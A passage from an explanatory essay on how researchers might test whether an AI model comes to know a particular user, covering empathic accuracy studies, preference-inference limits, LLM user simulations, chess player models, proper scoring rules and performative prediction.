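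The method suits text-based assistants surprisingly well. Hall and Schmid Mast showed some viewers the full video and gave others only the sound, a transcript or the silent video. Words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then visible cues. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by about 2 percent, while removing the sound lowered it by 54 percent. The advantage of words may come partly from the scoring, since a written note can record only what its writer could put into words.

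The method works less well for needs than for worries, because a manager who would benefit from a second person on the schedule may never have thought about needing one. Researchers could ask her during the replay what would have helped at each point, but her answer would be a guess.

### Scoring a language model

Tests of empathy in language models can avoid these difficulties by using invented people. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave eleven models standard psychological tests. In one, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, the test-taker reads about a situation and judges what the person in it would most likely feel. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 80 percent, against 71 percent for 118 psychology students. Three models got full marks on a set of short stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, but the human comparison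 groups for the stories were children, and the highest-scoring group was British eight-year-olds.

Models had become good at this kind of question by 2024. But like the Sally test, these tests measure a general ability rather than knowledge of a particular user.

Ickes's procedure would adapt fairly easily to an assistant. The manager works with it for an hour while software records the screen. Afterwards she replays the session with a researcher and notes what she was thinking at particular moments. The assistant never sees these notes. For each of those moments, it receives the recording up to that point and writes a short guess at her thoughts. Raters who don't know where the guesses came from score each one against her note for that moment, her notes for other moments, and other managers' notes. A second copy of the assistant, with no memory of her, does the same task. If the copy that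 remembers her scores higher, and by a wider margin than it would with memories of another manager, it has learned something about what goes on in her mind.

### One pattern of behaviour, many possible wants

If asking her is impractical or she won't say, an observer can try to infer what she wants from what she does. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes someone's behaviour and infers the *reward function*, a score for how much the person wants each outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, even if the observer can predict everything the person will do.

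The difficulty is that people don't always act in their own best interests. Behaviour therefore depends both on what someone wants and on how they turn wants into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the *planner*. In their notation,

p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the policy, a full list of what the person does in each situation. An observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R. For any behaviour and any set of wants whatever, there is some planner that connects them.

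Suppose the manager asks for a progress report whenever a deadline is near and at no other time. All four accounts below predict this perfectly.

| What she wants | How she acts on it | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Projects finished on time | Sensibly | Getting the project finished on time |
| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
| To ask for reports near deadlines, for its own sake | She takes whichever action pleases her most at that moment | More chances to ask |
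| Projects finished late | She always does what best serves the opposite of her wants | Delaying the project |

The last three are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together. Any such program already contains the person's behaviour, because applying the planner to the wants produces it. The habit account adds only a few lines of code to the behaviour, so it is about as short as an account can be. The third account is nearly as short for the same reason. The fourth is the first with two minus signs added, so it is barely longer than the first.

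The sensible account probably needs a longer program than the habit account, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each one is. This last step is an argument, not a proof, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. Still, a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose the first row over the fourth.

Inferring the wrong wants can lead to large losses. Suppose that under one set of wants the best available plan is worth 10 to the manager, the worst is worth 0, and the assistant's plan is worth 4, a shortfall of 6. If her wants are exactly the reverse, every value changes sign, so the best plan is worth 0 and the assistant's is worth −4, a shortfall of 4. The two shortfalls add up to 10 whatever the plan, so one of them must be at least 5. An assistant that cannot rule out either set of wants therefore always risks at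 least half of the worst possible loss.

### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that some **added assumptions** are unavoidable. People judge one another's wants every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people usually want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Machine learning researchers often assume that people choose noisily but sensibly, with the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value to them. That rules out the explanation that the manager works against her own wants, but not the explanation that she loves asking for reports. Ruling out the second explanation takes a further assumption about what people find worth wanting.

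Such assumptions can be wrong. If the manager always forgets to ask for reports while travelling, a program that treats all slips as random will infer that she cares less about deadlines when she is away. A language model has probably learned many of people's ordinary assumptions from human writing, including that people forget things on trips. But a model trained on text in which managers are usually anxious might infer anxiety where there is none.

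Another reply is to use **other kinds of evidence**, most simply by asking her. Her answer is also behaviour, and she could give the same answer without meaning it. But we need only the mild assumption that people usually tell the truth about what they want when they have no reason to hide it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so the questions need to be repeated in different forms even when the answers are sincere.

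**Tests in new situations** can decide between sensible accounts of the manager, if the situations are well chosen and shared assumptions have already ruled out the absurd accounts. A real assistant has seen her in only a few dozen situations, and two sensible accounts may both fit all of those but imply different behaviour in a new one. The tests cannot answer the full argument, which assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

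### The parallel dispute about animals

Animal researchers have argued for decades over a closely related problem. In one well-known type of experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee tends to take food that a dominant one could not see being hidden. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2007 that this does not show that the chimpanzee understands what the dominant animal has seen, because it may simply have a rule to avoid food that a dominant animal has been facing. A chimpanzee that did think about seeing would have to use the same visible cue and would act the same way, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

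Andrew Whiten suggested that an intermediate state can explain an animal's behaviour more simply than many separate rules. If five cues each affect four actions, separate rules require twenty links. A single intermediate state, such as "has seen the food", requires only nine, five from the cues and four to the actions. This is a reason to think the animal has some intermediate state, but it doesn't show that the state represents seeing.

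A more direct answer is to remove the cues. Cecilia Heyes proposed the basic design in 1998, and Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a version with great apes in 2019. Each ape first got to know one of two new barriers that looked the same from a distance, but one was see-through from close up and the other was opaque. All the apes then watched a video in which a man saw an object being hidden and went behind such a barrier. While he was there, someone moved the object and then took it away. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked in advance towards the place where the man had last seen the object.

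Since every ape saw the same video, a rule about the man's visible behaviour cannot explain the difference. The apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see. A determined sceptic could say that the apes had learned a rule about what anyone behind that barrier fails to do, without understanding seeing at all. Tests that rely on where a subject looks in advance have also been hard to replicate with young children. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than another demonstration with familiar cues would be.

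A similar test would work on an assistant. Two copies try out a new progress dashboard through a guest account set up like the manager's. One copy finds the schedule, and the other finds a blank page. Both then learn only that the manager has opened her dashboard. Her visible behaviour is the same for both, so if the copy that found a blank page is more confident that she will soon ask for a report, it is using its own experience to infer what she knows.

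### Fear of delay or a wish for control?

The manager may request reports because she is afraid of missing the deadline or because she likes to control what her team does. In either case she would request one whenever a deadline is near, so an assistant could forecast her requests for a year without finding out which explanation is right.

The explanations lead to different predictions if the assistant offers the manager a guaranteed deadline with no reports, perhaps because a supplier has agreed to deliver finished work by that date. She should accept if she fears delay, but refuse or ask for reports anyway if she wants control. She might also refuse because she doesn't believe the guarantee, so the assistant also needs to make a separate offer of daily reports with a deadline that may slip.

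| Why she asks for reports | Guaranteed deadline, no reports | Daily reports, deadline may slip |
|---|---|---|
| She fears delay and trusts the guarantee | Accepts | Refuses |
| She fears delay and doubts the guarantee | Refuses | Refuses |
| She wants control | Refuses | Accepts |

A manager's replies to two offers are evidence about what she wants. To find out whether the assistant already knew, researchers must record its forecasts before making the offers. An assistant that has learned only that approaching deadlines lead to requests has no basis for predicting either reply. One that has identified her fear of delay should predict both correctly and do better than a forecast based on managers in general.

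The offers have to be genuine, because a manager who discovers that the guarantee was invented has good reason to behave differently afterwards. A single pair of replies could also mislead, since she may want both things to some degree or accept an offer out of politeness, so the test needs repeating on other projects.

### Stand-ins for the truth

Other people's judgment is a risky substitute for her own account or a well-designed offer, because even people who know someone well can be badly overconfident. In an experiment that Epley describes, couples who had been together for an average of ten years predicted each other's answers to 20 questions on a seven-point scale. They got 4.9 exactly right, compared with 2.85 for random guessing, but believed they had got 12.6 right. A generic baseline would probably have beaten random guessing too, so the improvement may not all come from knowing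 the partner. Outsiders are also poor at noticing concealment. Across hundreds of experiments, people correctly told truth from lies 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Experimenters can test an assistant against known needs and concerns by using simulated users, which are language models playing people whose traits and preferences the experimenters have fixed. For example, they can instruct a model to play a manager who fears losing her engineer and won't bring it up, then check whether the assistant infers that fear. However, a real manager with the same fear might not act anything like the simulation.

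| Stand-in | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Thoughts and worries that never affect behaviour | The person may forget, hide or not notice something, or repeat what the assistant has told her about herself |
| Later behaviour | Forecasts of what she will do, and choices between rival explanations in new situations | Different wants can produce the same act, people break promises they meant to keep, and the assistant may have influenced the outcome |
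| Third-party judgment | Needs she hasn't recognized, and habits she cannot see in herself | Judges may share a stereotype, miss what she conceals, or be much more confident than accurate |
| A simulated user's fixed state | Exact scoring, and many repetitions with one detail changed | The simulation may reveal its state too easily or act on it unlike a person, and an assistant built on a similar model may share its assumptions |

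## How well do language models predict particular people?

The most encouraging evidence comes from long interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. They put each transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to answer as that person, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the first version of the study, the simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when they answered again two weeks later.

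That figure means little without a generic baseline to compare it with. A later revision, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, includes a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the sample.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched exactly | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
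| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the participants' most common answer would already score 75 percent on the scale that produced the 85 percent score. Demographic details such as age, race and party added about one point to this baseline. Interviews added much more, and interviews and surveys together closed two thirds of the gap between the baseline and participants' own consistency.

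Much of this gain seems to come from knowledge of individuals. Park and colleagues compared simulations of 200 participants with the model's default answers, which it gave without information about anyone. Simulations built from demographic details matched the defaults 75 percent of the time and the actual person 61 percent of the time. Those built from interviews and surveys matched the defaults 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent.

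The interviews helped because participants had stated the answer to about one question in ten and given some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. Bullet-point summaries worked nearly as well as full transcripts (68.7 percent), so the model mostly used what people said, not how they said it. Deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered the score by only 2.3 points.

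The gain from adding interviews and surveys disappeared when people made choices with real money. Participants played five standard economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the simulations with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later, so a more accurate prediction was possible. The simulations tended to choose whatever earned the most, and giving them more information about the person did not correct this.

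### Where the generic baseline wins

Ahn, Mao and Lee got a much less favourable result when they compared other research teams' simulations with the average human answer in four datasets (an earlier section explains their measures).

| Dataset | Language model | Model's accuracy | Generic baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy: 18 studies on new topics | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
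| Twin-2K-500: a long survey of 2,058 people | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES: a US political survey from 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210: 40 social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition varies between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The baseline was more accurate in every comparison, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

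Twin-2K-500 shows how easily a study can miss that its simulations are poor at predicting individuals. It compared the simulations with how consistently the participants themselves answered, and the simulations looked good. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the simulations reached 89 percent of the participants' own consistency, but the generic baseline reached 92.6 percent. Another team used the same simulations to predict the participants' answers in new studies and found that the simulations were poor at telling one participant from another.

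In Twin-2K-500, the model's de-meaned R² was 5.3 percent, about 9 percent of the test-retest ceiling of 61.2 percent, so people's inconsistency doesn't explain the low score. Most of the stable differences between people are in how they answer particular questions, which Ahn and colleagues call the *person-by-item signal*. Few are in a general tendency to answer high or low, the *person signal*. The model was worse at predicting the person-by-item signal than the person signal.

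| Predictor | Share of person signal recovered | Share of person-by-item signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 32% | 10% |
| The person's own earlier answer | 88% | 58% |

The model's success depended heavily on the question. On ten questions about support for particular policies, it recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On 29 others, it recovered less than a hundredth, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. The profiles may have contained nothing relevant to the 29 questions, or the model may have failed to use the relevant information.

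Richer profiles improved predictions only slightly. In the Megastudy, de-meaned R² was 0.1 percent with an empty profile, 2.2 percent with demographic details and 4.4 percent with all of the participant's answers to earlier surveys. The swap test in an earlier section showed that this score depended on having the right person's profile. But the test swapped profiles between any two participants in a study, so it could not distinguish knowledge of a person from knowledge of their demographic group. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.2 and 3.4 percent on the same task. All of them are at least a year old, and stronger ones might do better.

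### Does fine-tuning help?

One team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on the Megastudy participants' earlier survey answers. This made the simulated population more lifelike but the individual predictions worse. For each question, the spread of predictions across people rose from 63 to 93 percent of the spread in real answers. But the person-by-item signal the model recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variation to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, it fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

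Park and colleagues improved an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0 to 75.2 percent by fine-tuning it on other participants' answers to the questions used in the test. On SocSci210, though, a model fine-tuned on 170 experiments had a de-meaned R² of 7.6 percent on those experiments but only 0.7 percent on 40 new ones, where an ordinary model without that training scored 1.8 percent. Fine-tuning seems to teach a model how different people answer the questions it was trained on. That may be less useful to an assistant, whose user keeps facing situations that the training data didn't cover.

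### Is the comparison fair?

The generic baseline has an advantage because it is calculated from other people's answers to the same question. The language model had no access to those answers and had to estimate the average. In the Megastudy, the model's averages were wrong by 8.6 points out of 100, so some of the baseline's lead comes from better information about people in general.

That cannot explain the low de-meaned R², which gives no credit for knowing the average. Correcting all the model's averages raises its score in the Megastudy only from 4.4 to 5.7 percent. A rough calculation suggests that the model would still lose to the baseline on squared error. A score of 5.7 percent is a correlation of about 0.24, and the predictions were typically 0.63 times as spread out as the real answers. In Cronbach's error formula, with the spread of the real answers set to 1, this gives

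0.63² + 1² − 2 × 0.24 × 0.63 ≈ 1.09

while the baseline's error is 1. Shrinking the predictions towards the average, to a spread of 0.24, would reduce the error to about 0.94. The model had some real information about individuals but, like Cronbach's teacher, made guesses that were too bold for how little it knew.

Ahn and colleagues also fitted a *ridge regression*, a simple statistical formula, to the survey records behind the profiles. It reached a de-meaned R² of 9.0 percent in the Megastudy and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, about two and three times the language model's respective scores. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants which parts of a record predict the answer to each question, while the language model had to work that out from general knowledge. Ahn and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a reference point, not a competitor. Its higher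 scores still show that the records held more usable information than the language model extracted. A company with millions of users could learn such patterns, but an assistant facing a new kind of decision would have to rely on general knowledge, as the language model did.

The objection also makes Park and colleagues' result more impressive, since their simulations beat the most common answer by 13.5 points without seeing anyone's answers to the target questions. The content of the questions probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than the strength of the models. Model strength isn't the main reason, because the much smaller Qwen model also beat the most common answer by almost ten points before any fine-tuning. The General Social Survey asks about religion, politics and family, which people discuss at length in an interview about their lives, whereas many of Ahn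 and colleagues' questions came from experiments on topics that the profiles barely touched. The economic games and the ten policy questions also fit this explanation. The scoring differed too, as Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Ahn and colleagues mostly measured how far off each prediction was, which favours predicting an average.

### When people say what they will do

Users often announce a decision before making it. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether these announcements make decisions easy to predict, using a game in which people had a reason to mislead. Forty-two students at a Chinese university played six rounds with each of five AI agents, 1,260 rounds in all. Each agent was GPT-4o instructed to display one personality trait strongly. In every round, the student could chat with the agent, and then both chose whether to cooperate. If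 both cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one cooperated, the defector got 3 points and the cooperator got none. If both defected, neither got any.

Eight open-weight models later predicted the students' choices. Using only the record of earlier choices, they gave the higher chance of cooperation to the right round 80 percent of the time when shown one round in which a student cooperated and one in which a student defected. Adding all the conversations barely changed the figure, to 79 percent.

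Two large changes do not show in the overall score. The next table covers rounds in which students said what they would do. It shows how often the models were right when given the current game's choices, first without and then with the current round's conversation.

| | Rounds | Without conversation | With conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student kept their word | 470 | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke their word | 176 | 65% | 17% |
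| All | 646 | 73% | 74% |

A predictor that always believed the student would have been right in 470 of the 646 rounds (73 percent). When the models were shown the conversation, they were right barely more often than that.

The students' statements had some predictive value. When students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, they followed through 40 percent of the time. The models put the chance at 13 percent from past choices alone and at 69 percent after reading the conversation. When Zhang and colleagues added a record that paired each earlier statement with what the student had actually done, the average estimate fell to 40 percent, matching the actual rate. This result is based on only 53 rounds from 20 students, but it suggests that the models could use evidence of unreliability when given it directly, though they did not assemble it themselves from separate lists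 of statements and choices.

The models also missed differences in how students responded to the agents. Students cooperated in 70.6 percent of rounds with the agreeable agent and 54.5 percent with the extraverted one, while the models predicted 64.5 and 63.1 percent. Across all five agents the errors nearly cancelled, leaving an average bias of −0.1 points. These errors concern how people in general respond to an agent. There was weaker evidence that the models also mispredicted particular pairs of student and agent. Students cooperated somewhat more with an agent whose main trait they shared, and the predictions barely reflected this. Giving the models the students' personality scores corrected only about a quarter of that error.

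Current systems may do better than these results suggest. The eight models had between 9 and 36 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and the researchers turned off reasoning before answering. A stronger model that reasons first might well be more suspicious of a promise. The participants all came from one university and played for low stakes. The agents differed in both how often they cooperated and how they talked, so the students may have been responding to either.

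### Sounding like someone

Other researchers ask a model to write a user's next message and compare it with the real one. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used test material from about 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews, emails and chats with assistants. For most of this material, the model received a profile summarizing up to 20 of the person's earlier messages. A second language model judged how well the generated message matched the main points of the real one, such as its stance and emotion.

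The scores were low. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model averaged 9.5 out of 100, and HumanLM, which learned to work out the person's likely beliefs, goals and feelings before writing, averaged 13.2. A person might make quite different points on another day, and nobody asked these people to reply a second time. The scores are therefore best for comparing systems, because there is no measure of how well a person's own second reply would score.

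A model trained simply to reproduce people's messages scored 6.5, worse than the model it started from. Wu and colleagues observed that it copied users' tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion. Such a model might write to a client in a project manager's style, with her greeting and short sentences, but accept a delay she would have refused.

In a separate trial, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies generated by three systems. Of these participants, 41 percent judged HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. All three systems had the participant's profile, so the trial shows that HumanLM's training was better, but not how much any system gained from having that profile.

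A model can get much better at predicting messages without any information about the people writing them. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model to write like chatbot users in general and tested it on people absent from its training data. The model received a summary of each conversation's purpose but no information about the writer. Its *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the real text, was 4.3, compared with 21.4 for an assistant model of the same size. Most of that improvement must come from learning that users write more briefly, vaguely and carelessly than assistants do.

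In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for replies that a judge could not tell from the user's own. In chats, people who saw a user's history and two replies picked the model's as the real one 57 percent of the time. A model can pass as the user without predicting what the user said, because the same person could plausibly have said many things. On Reddit, by contrast, GPT-5's long replies covered many of the points people had made but read like an assistant's.

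*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a simulator that writes more like a user also behaves more like one. In 150 conversations from a large Chinese AI assistant, a simulated user took over partway through. The researchers compared its messages and its feedback, such as disliking a response or asking for another, with the real user's. Showing the simulator real messages from similar conversations made its own messages closer in meaning to the user's for 11 of 12 underlying models. But on each of three measures of how realistic the feedback was, only three of the ten models with complete results improved, and the average fell slightly. The examples were chosen to match the conversation, not the user, so even the improvement in the messages reflected how people in general reply.

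Hong and colleagues also tested whether a profile helps a model judge which of two responses a user preferred. The profile held seven broad facts, including age group, region, education and how often the person gives feedback. When the better response was the one that matched the user's preferred style, the profile raised accuracy for all 19 judging models, by an average of 10.7 points. When the better response was the one that recognized an underlying need, accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points. Knowing that someone is a well-educated adult in a large city may help a system choose between a long answer and a short one, but it is little help in working out what that person needs today.

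Some apparent personalization can also come from the mere presence of a profile. One judging model preferred responses written without the user's profile 62.5 percent of the time when it could not see the profile, and 54.8 percent when it could. Replacing the real profile with a scrambled one undid 57 percent of this change, so the other 43 percent did not depend on having the right facts about the user.

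### Chess players as individuals

In chess, models of individual players have predicted their moves better than a good model of players in general. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues started with Maia, a program trained to predict the moves of typical human players at a given level, and trained a separate copy on the online games of each of 400 players. The personal models correctly predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more moves than even the version of Maia closest to the player's own skill level.

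The researchers left out the first five moves by each side, and the personal models' advantage persisted late in the game, when almost every position was new. The advantage therefore did not come from players repeating familiar openings. The personal models were also better at predicting serious mistakes.

In the study's swap test, the researchers ran every personal model on every player's games and guessed that the player was the one whose model predicted best. With 100 games, they identified the right player out of 400 98 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent by chance. Accuracy fell to 55 percent when they left out the first 15 moves by each side. It rose to 99 percent when they used only the player's serious mistakes, so people's mistakes seem to be especially distinctive.

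A small advantage can identify someone so reliably because there are so many moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the right model will come out ahead with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of moves m satisfies

m > (24 / ε²) × [ln n + ln(1/δ)]

where n is the number of players and ε is how much better, in relative terms, a model does on its own player. With 400 players, accuracy of 55 percent instead of 50 (ε = 0.1) and a 10 percent chance of error, about 20,000 moves are enough. In practice 100 games, or roughly 4,000 moves, were plenty. Because ε is squared, half the advantage needs four times as many moves. An assistant might likewise know its user slightly better than a stranger would, and a test with 20 questions would have little chance of detecting it.

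The personal models needed a great deal of data.

| Games by the player | Best general model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, personalization made predictions worse, probably because the model treated accidents in a small sample as habits. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a later method that needs less data. With at most about 2,500 games per player, it beat Maia by more than 2.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from a better general model, because the method builds on *Maia-2* (2024), which already predicted players in general almost two points better than its rivals.

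Chess data have several advantages over surveys. They record what people did rather than what they said about themselves, and the past decisions are the same kind as the one being predicted. The program has the whole position and every legal move, whereas a survey profile may contain nothing relevant to the next question. Each player also supplies many examples. Five thousand games contain about 200,000 decisions, and a project manager who made 40 recorded decisions every working day would need around 20 years to produce as many.

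An assistant may need far less data than a model that predicts a chess player's moves, because people can explain their reasons to it. A manager, for example, can say in one sentence why she refuses late changes. Park and colleagues' interviews averaged only about 6,500 words per person. But the interviews improved predictions only on subjects they helped to explain, which did not include the economic games.

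## How would one show that predictions improve as an agent gets to know someone?

In 1995 Carol Marangoni, William Ickes and colleagues tested, in a clinical context, whether people get better at reading someone as they see more of them. Participants guessed the thoughts and feelings of the people they watched. Their guesses generally became more accurate with longer exposure to the same person, and improved faster when they received feedback about what that person had thought and felt. An assistant that works with a manager for three months gets plenty of exposure, and each reply she sends to a client gives it feedback on its predictions.

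A rising score can overstate improvement if the later test is easier. Barone and Hutchings (2005), in *Increasing empathic accuracy through practice and feedback in a clinical interviewing course*, gave some psychology graduate students a semester of practice, with feedback, at inferring a therapy client's thoughts and feelings. A control group got no such practice. Both groups became more accurate about feelings, partly because the second test was easier. The students who had practised did better on the second test than the control group, so the practice helped, but comparing only their own two scores would have overstated its effect.

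### Scoring a forecast

To test an assistant, researchers define an event that will clearly either happen or not, such as a manager refusing a client's request by Friday. The assistant then records a probability where the manager can't see it. After Friday, the researchers score the forecast.

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

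Brier score = (p − y)²

If the assistant gave a refusal 0.8 and she refused, the score is 0.04. If she accepted, it is 0.64. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 earns 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.) The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the assistant gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

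Both scores reward honesty. Suppose the assistant believes that the chance of a refusal is q but reports p. By its own lights, it should expect a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report. That term is smallest when p equals q, so the expected logarithmic score is also lowest there. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule *strictly proper* if only an honest report gives the best expected score.

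Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose researchers score forecasts by the gap between p and y without squaring it. An assistant that believes a refusal has a 70 percent chance expects a gap of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1, so it does better by pretending to be certain. Counting how often the outcome the assistant rated likelier happened doesn't reward misreporting, but it scores a forecast of 51 percent the same as one of 99 percent. An assistant could become much surer of the manager, with good reason, without its score changing.

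The two strictly proper scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the assistant puts the probability that she will refuse at 0.99 and she accepts, its Brier score is 0.98, and a forecast of 0.999 would raise that only to 0.998. The logarithmic score would rise from 4.6 to 6.9, and it has no upper limit. It is therefore the better choice if the assistant will act alone whenever it is nearly certain, though one bad forecast can then dominate the average. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournaments Good Judgement Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively.

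### Comparing the curve with a baseline

A forecaster's score depends on how predictable the events are as well as on how good the forecaster is. Meteorologists deal with this by comparing each forecast with a reference. For the temperature in Seattle on 4 July, Gneiting and Raftery explain, the reference might be the historical record for that date. For the manager, it is a generic baseline, such as how often managers in general refuse requests of that kind. The *skill score* is then

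skill = 1 − (agent's average error ÷ baseline's average error)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

Suppose that an assistant's average Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.12 over ten sessions. The fall could mean two quite different things.

| | Session 1 | Session 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's Brier score | 0.24 | 0.12 |
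| Case A: baseline's Brier score | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Case A: skill | 0 | 0 |
| Case B: baseline's Brier score | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Case B: skill | 0 | 0.5 |

In case A, either the manager or the questions became easier to predict. Perhaps the early requests were of a kind that managers refuse 60 percent of the time, while the later ones all came just before a launch, when managers refuse 86 percent. Someone who knows only these percentages and reports them every time can expect Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.12, from the term q(1 − q) above, so the assistant may have learned nothing about this manager. In case B, the requests stayed just as hard to predict from general knowledge, but the assistant's error was half the baseline's.

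Each session needs many events to forecast. With ten forecasts at 86 percent, chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.08 in either direction, two thirds of the 0.12 being measured. With a hundred forecasts, the typical movement is 0.025.

Pooling events also reduces a problem with skill scores, which Gneiting and Raftery warn are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Suppose the baseline probability that she refuses is always 0.6, the assistant believes the same, and researchers calculate skill separately for each event and average the results. The baseline's error is 0.16 when she refuses and 0.36 when she accepts, so dividing by it gives mistakes about refusals more weight. By reporting 0.77 instead of 0.6, the assistant could expect a skill of 0.14 without any extra knowledge. If researchers instead add up the Brier score errors over many events and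 divide once, the advantage of such misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Why skill might rise without any knowledge of her

**Easier questions** do not always lower the baseline's error. The later requests might come with emails in which the manager partly reveals her answer. Anyone who read the emails would then predict her better, but a baseline calculated from general refusal rates would not improve. Researchers who control the order of the questions can randomize it. Otherwise, they can give the same emails to a copy of the assistant that has never dealt with her. If that copy improves just as much, the emails explain the improvement.

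The assistant may also have **learned about users in general**. Its maker might release a better model in week six, or the assistant might learn that everyone in this company refuses requests in December. Either would raise its skill as in case B, because the generic baseline accounts for neither. Researchers should therefore keep the model version fixed and compare the assistant with a copy that has spent the same ten sessions with another manager in the same company.

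People also **adapt to their assistants**. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) describes an imagined team lead whose assistant keeps giving work to colleagues who have told it about personal constraints. The colleagues stop mentioning their constraints, and the assistant doesn't ask, so it loses evidence about them. Adaptation could also make an assistant's model of someone look better than it is. A manager who finds that her assistant copes best with short requests in a fixed form may start writing them that way, which makes her next message easier to predict. Comparison with a fresh copy of the assistant is again a useful check, because the copy would predict her new style just as easily. Researchers can also score forecasts of what she does away from the assistant, such as what she tells her engineer in person.

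### When the agent changes the person

The most awkward possibility is that the assistant's forecasts change the manager's behavior to match them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced this problem to machine learning in 2020 as *performative prediction*, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Forecasts can also change behavior in ways that make them wrong, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers fill it.

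Ordinary machine learning measures a model's average error on data that the model does not affect. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use, the quantity to measure is

performative risk = Risk(θ, D(θ))

They call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. Such a model can score well and still be uninformative. Suppose that the manager, without the assistant, would refuse half of a client's requests in no detectable pattern. The assistant drafts whichever reply it thinks more likely, and because she is busy, she follows the draft 90 percent of the time. An assistant that always expects refusals will then be right 90 percent of the time, and so will one that always expects acceptances. Either could forecast with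 90 percent confidence and earn a Brier score of 0.09, although the best possible score on her unaided replies is 0.25. Retraining on the resulting records would change neither assistant. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change the model.

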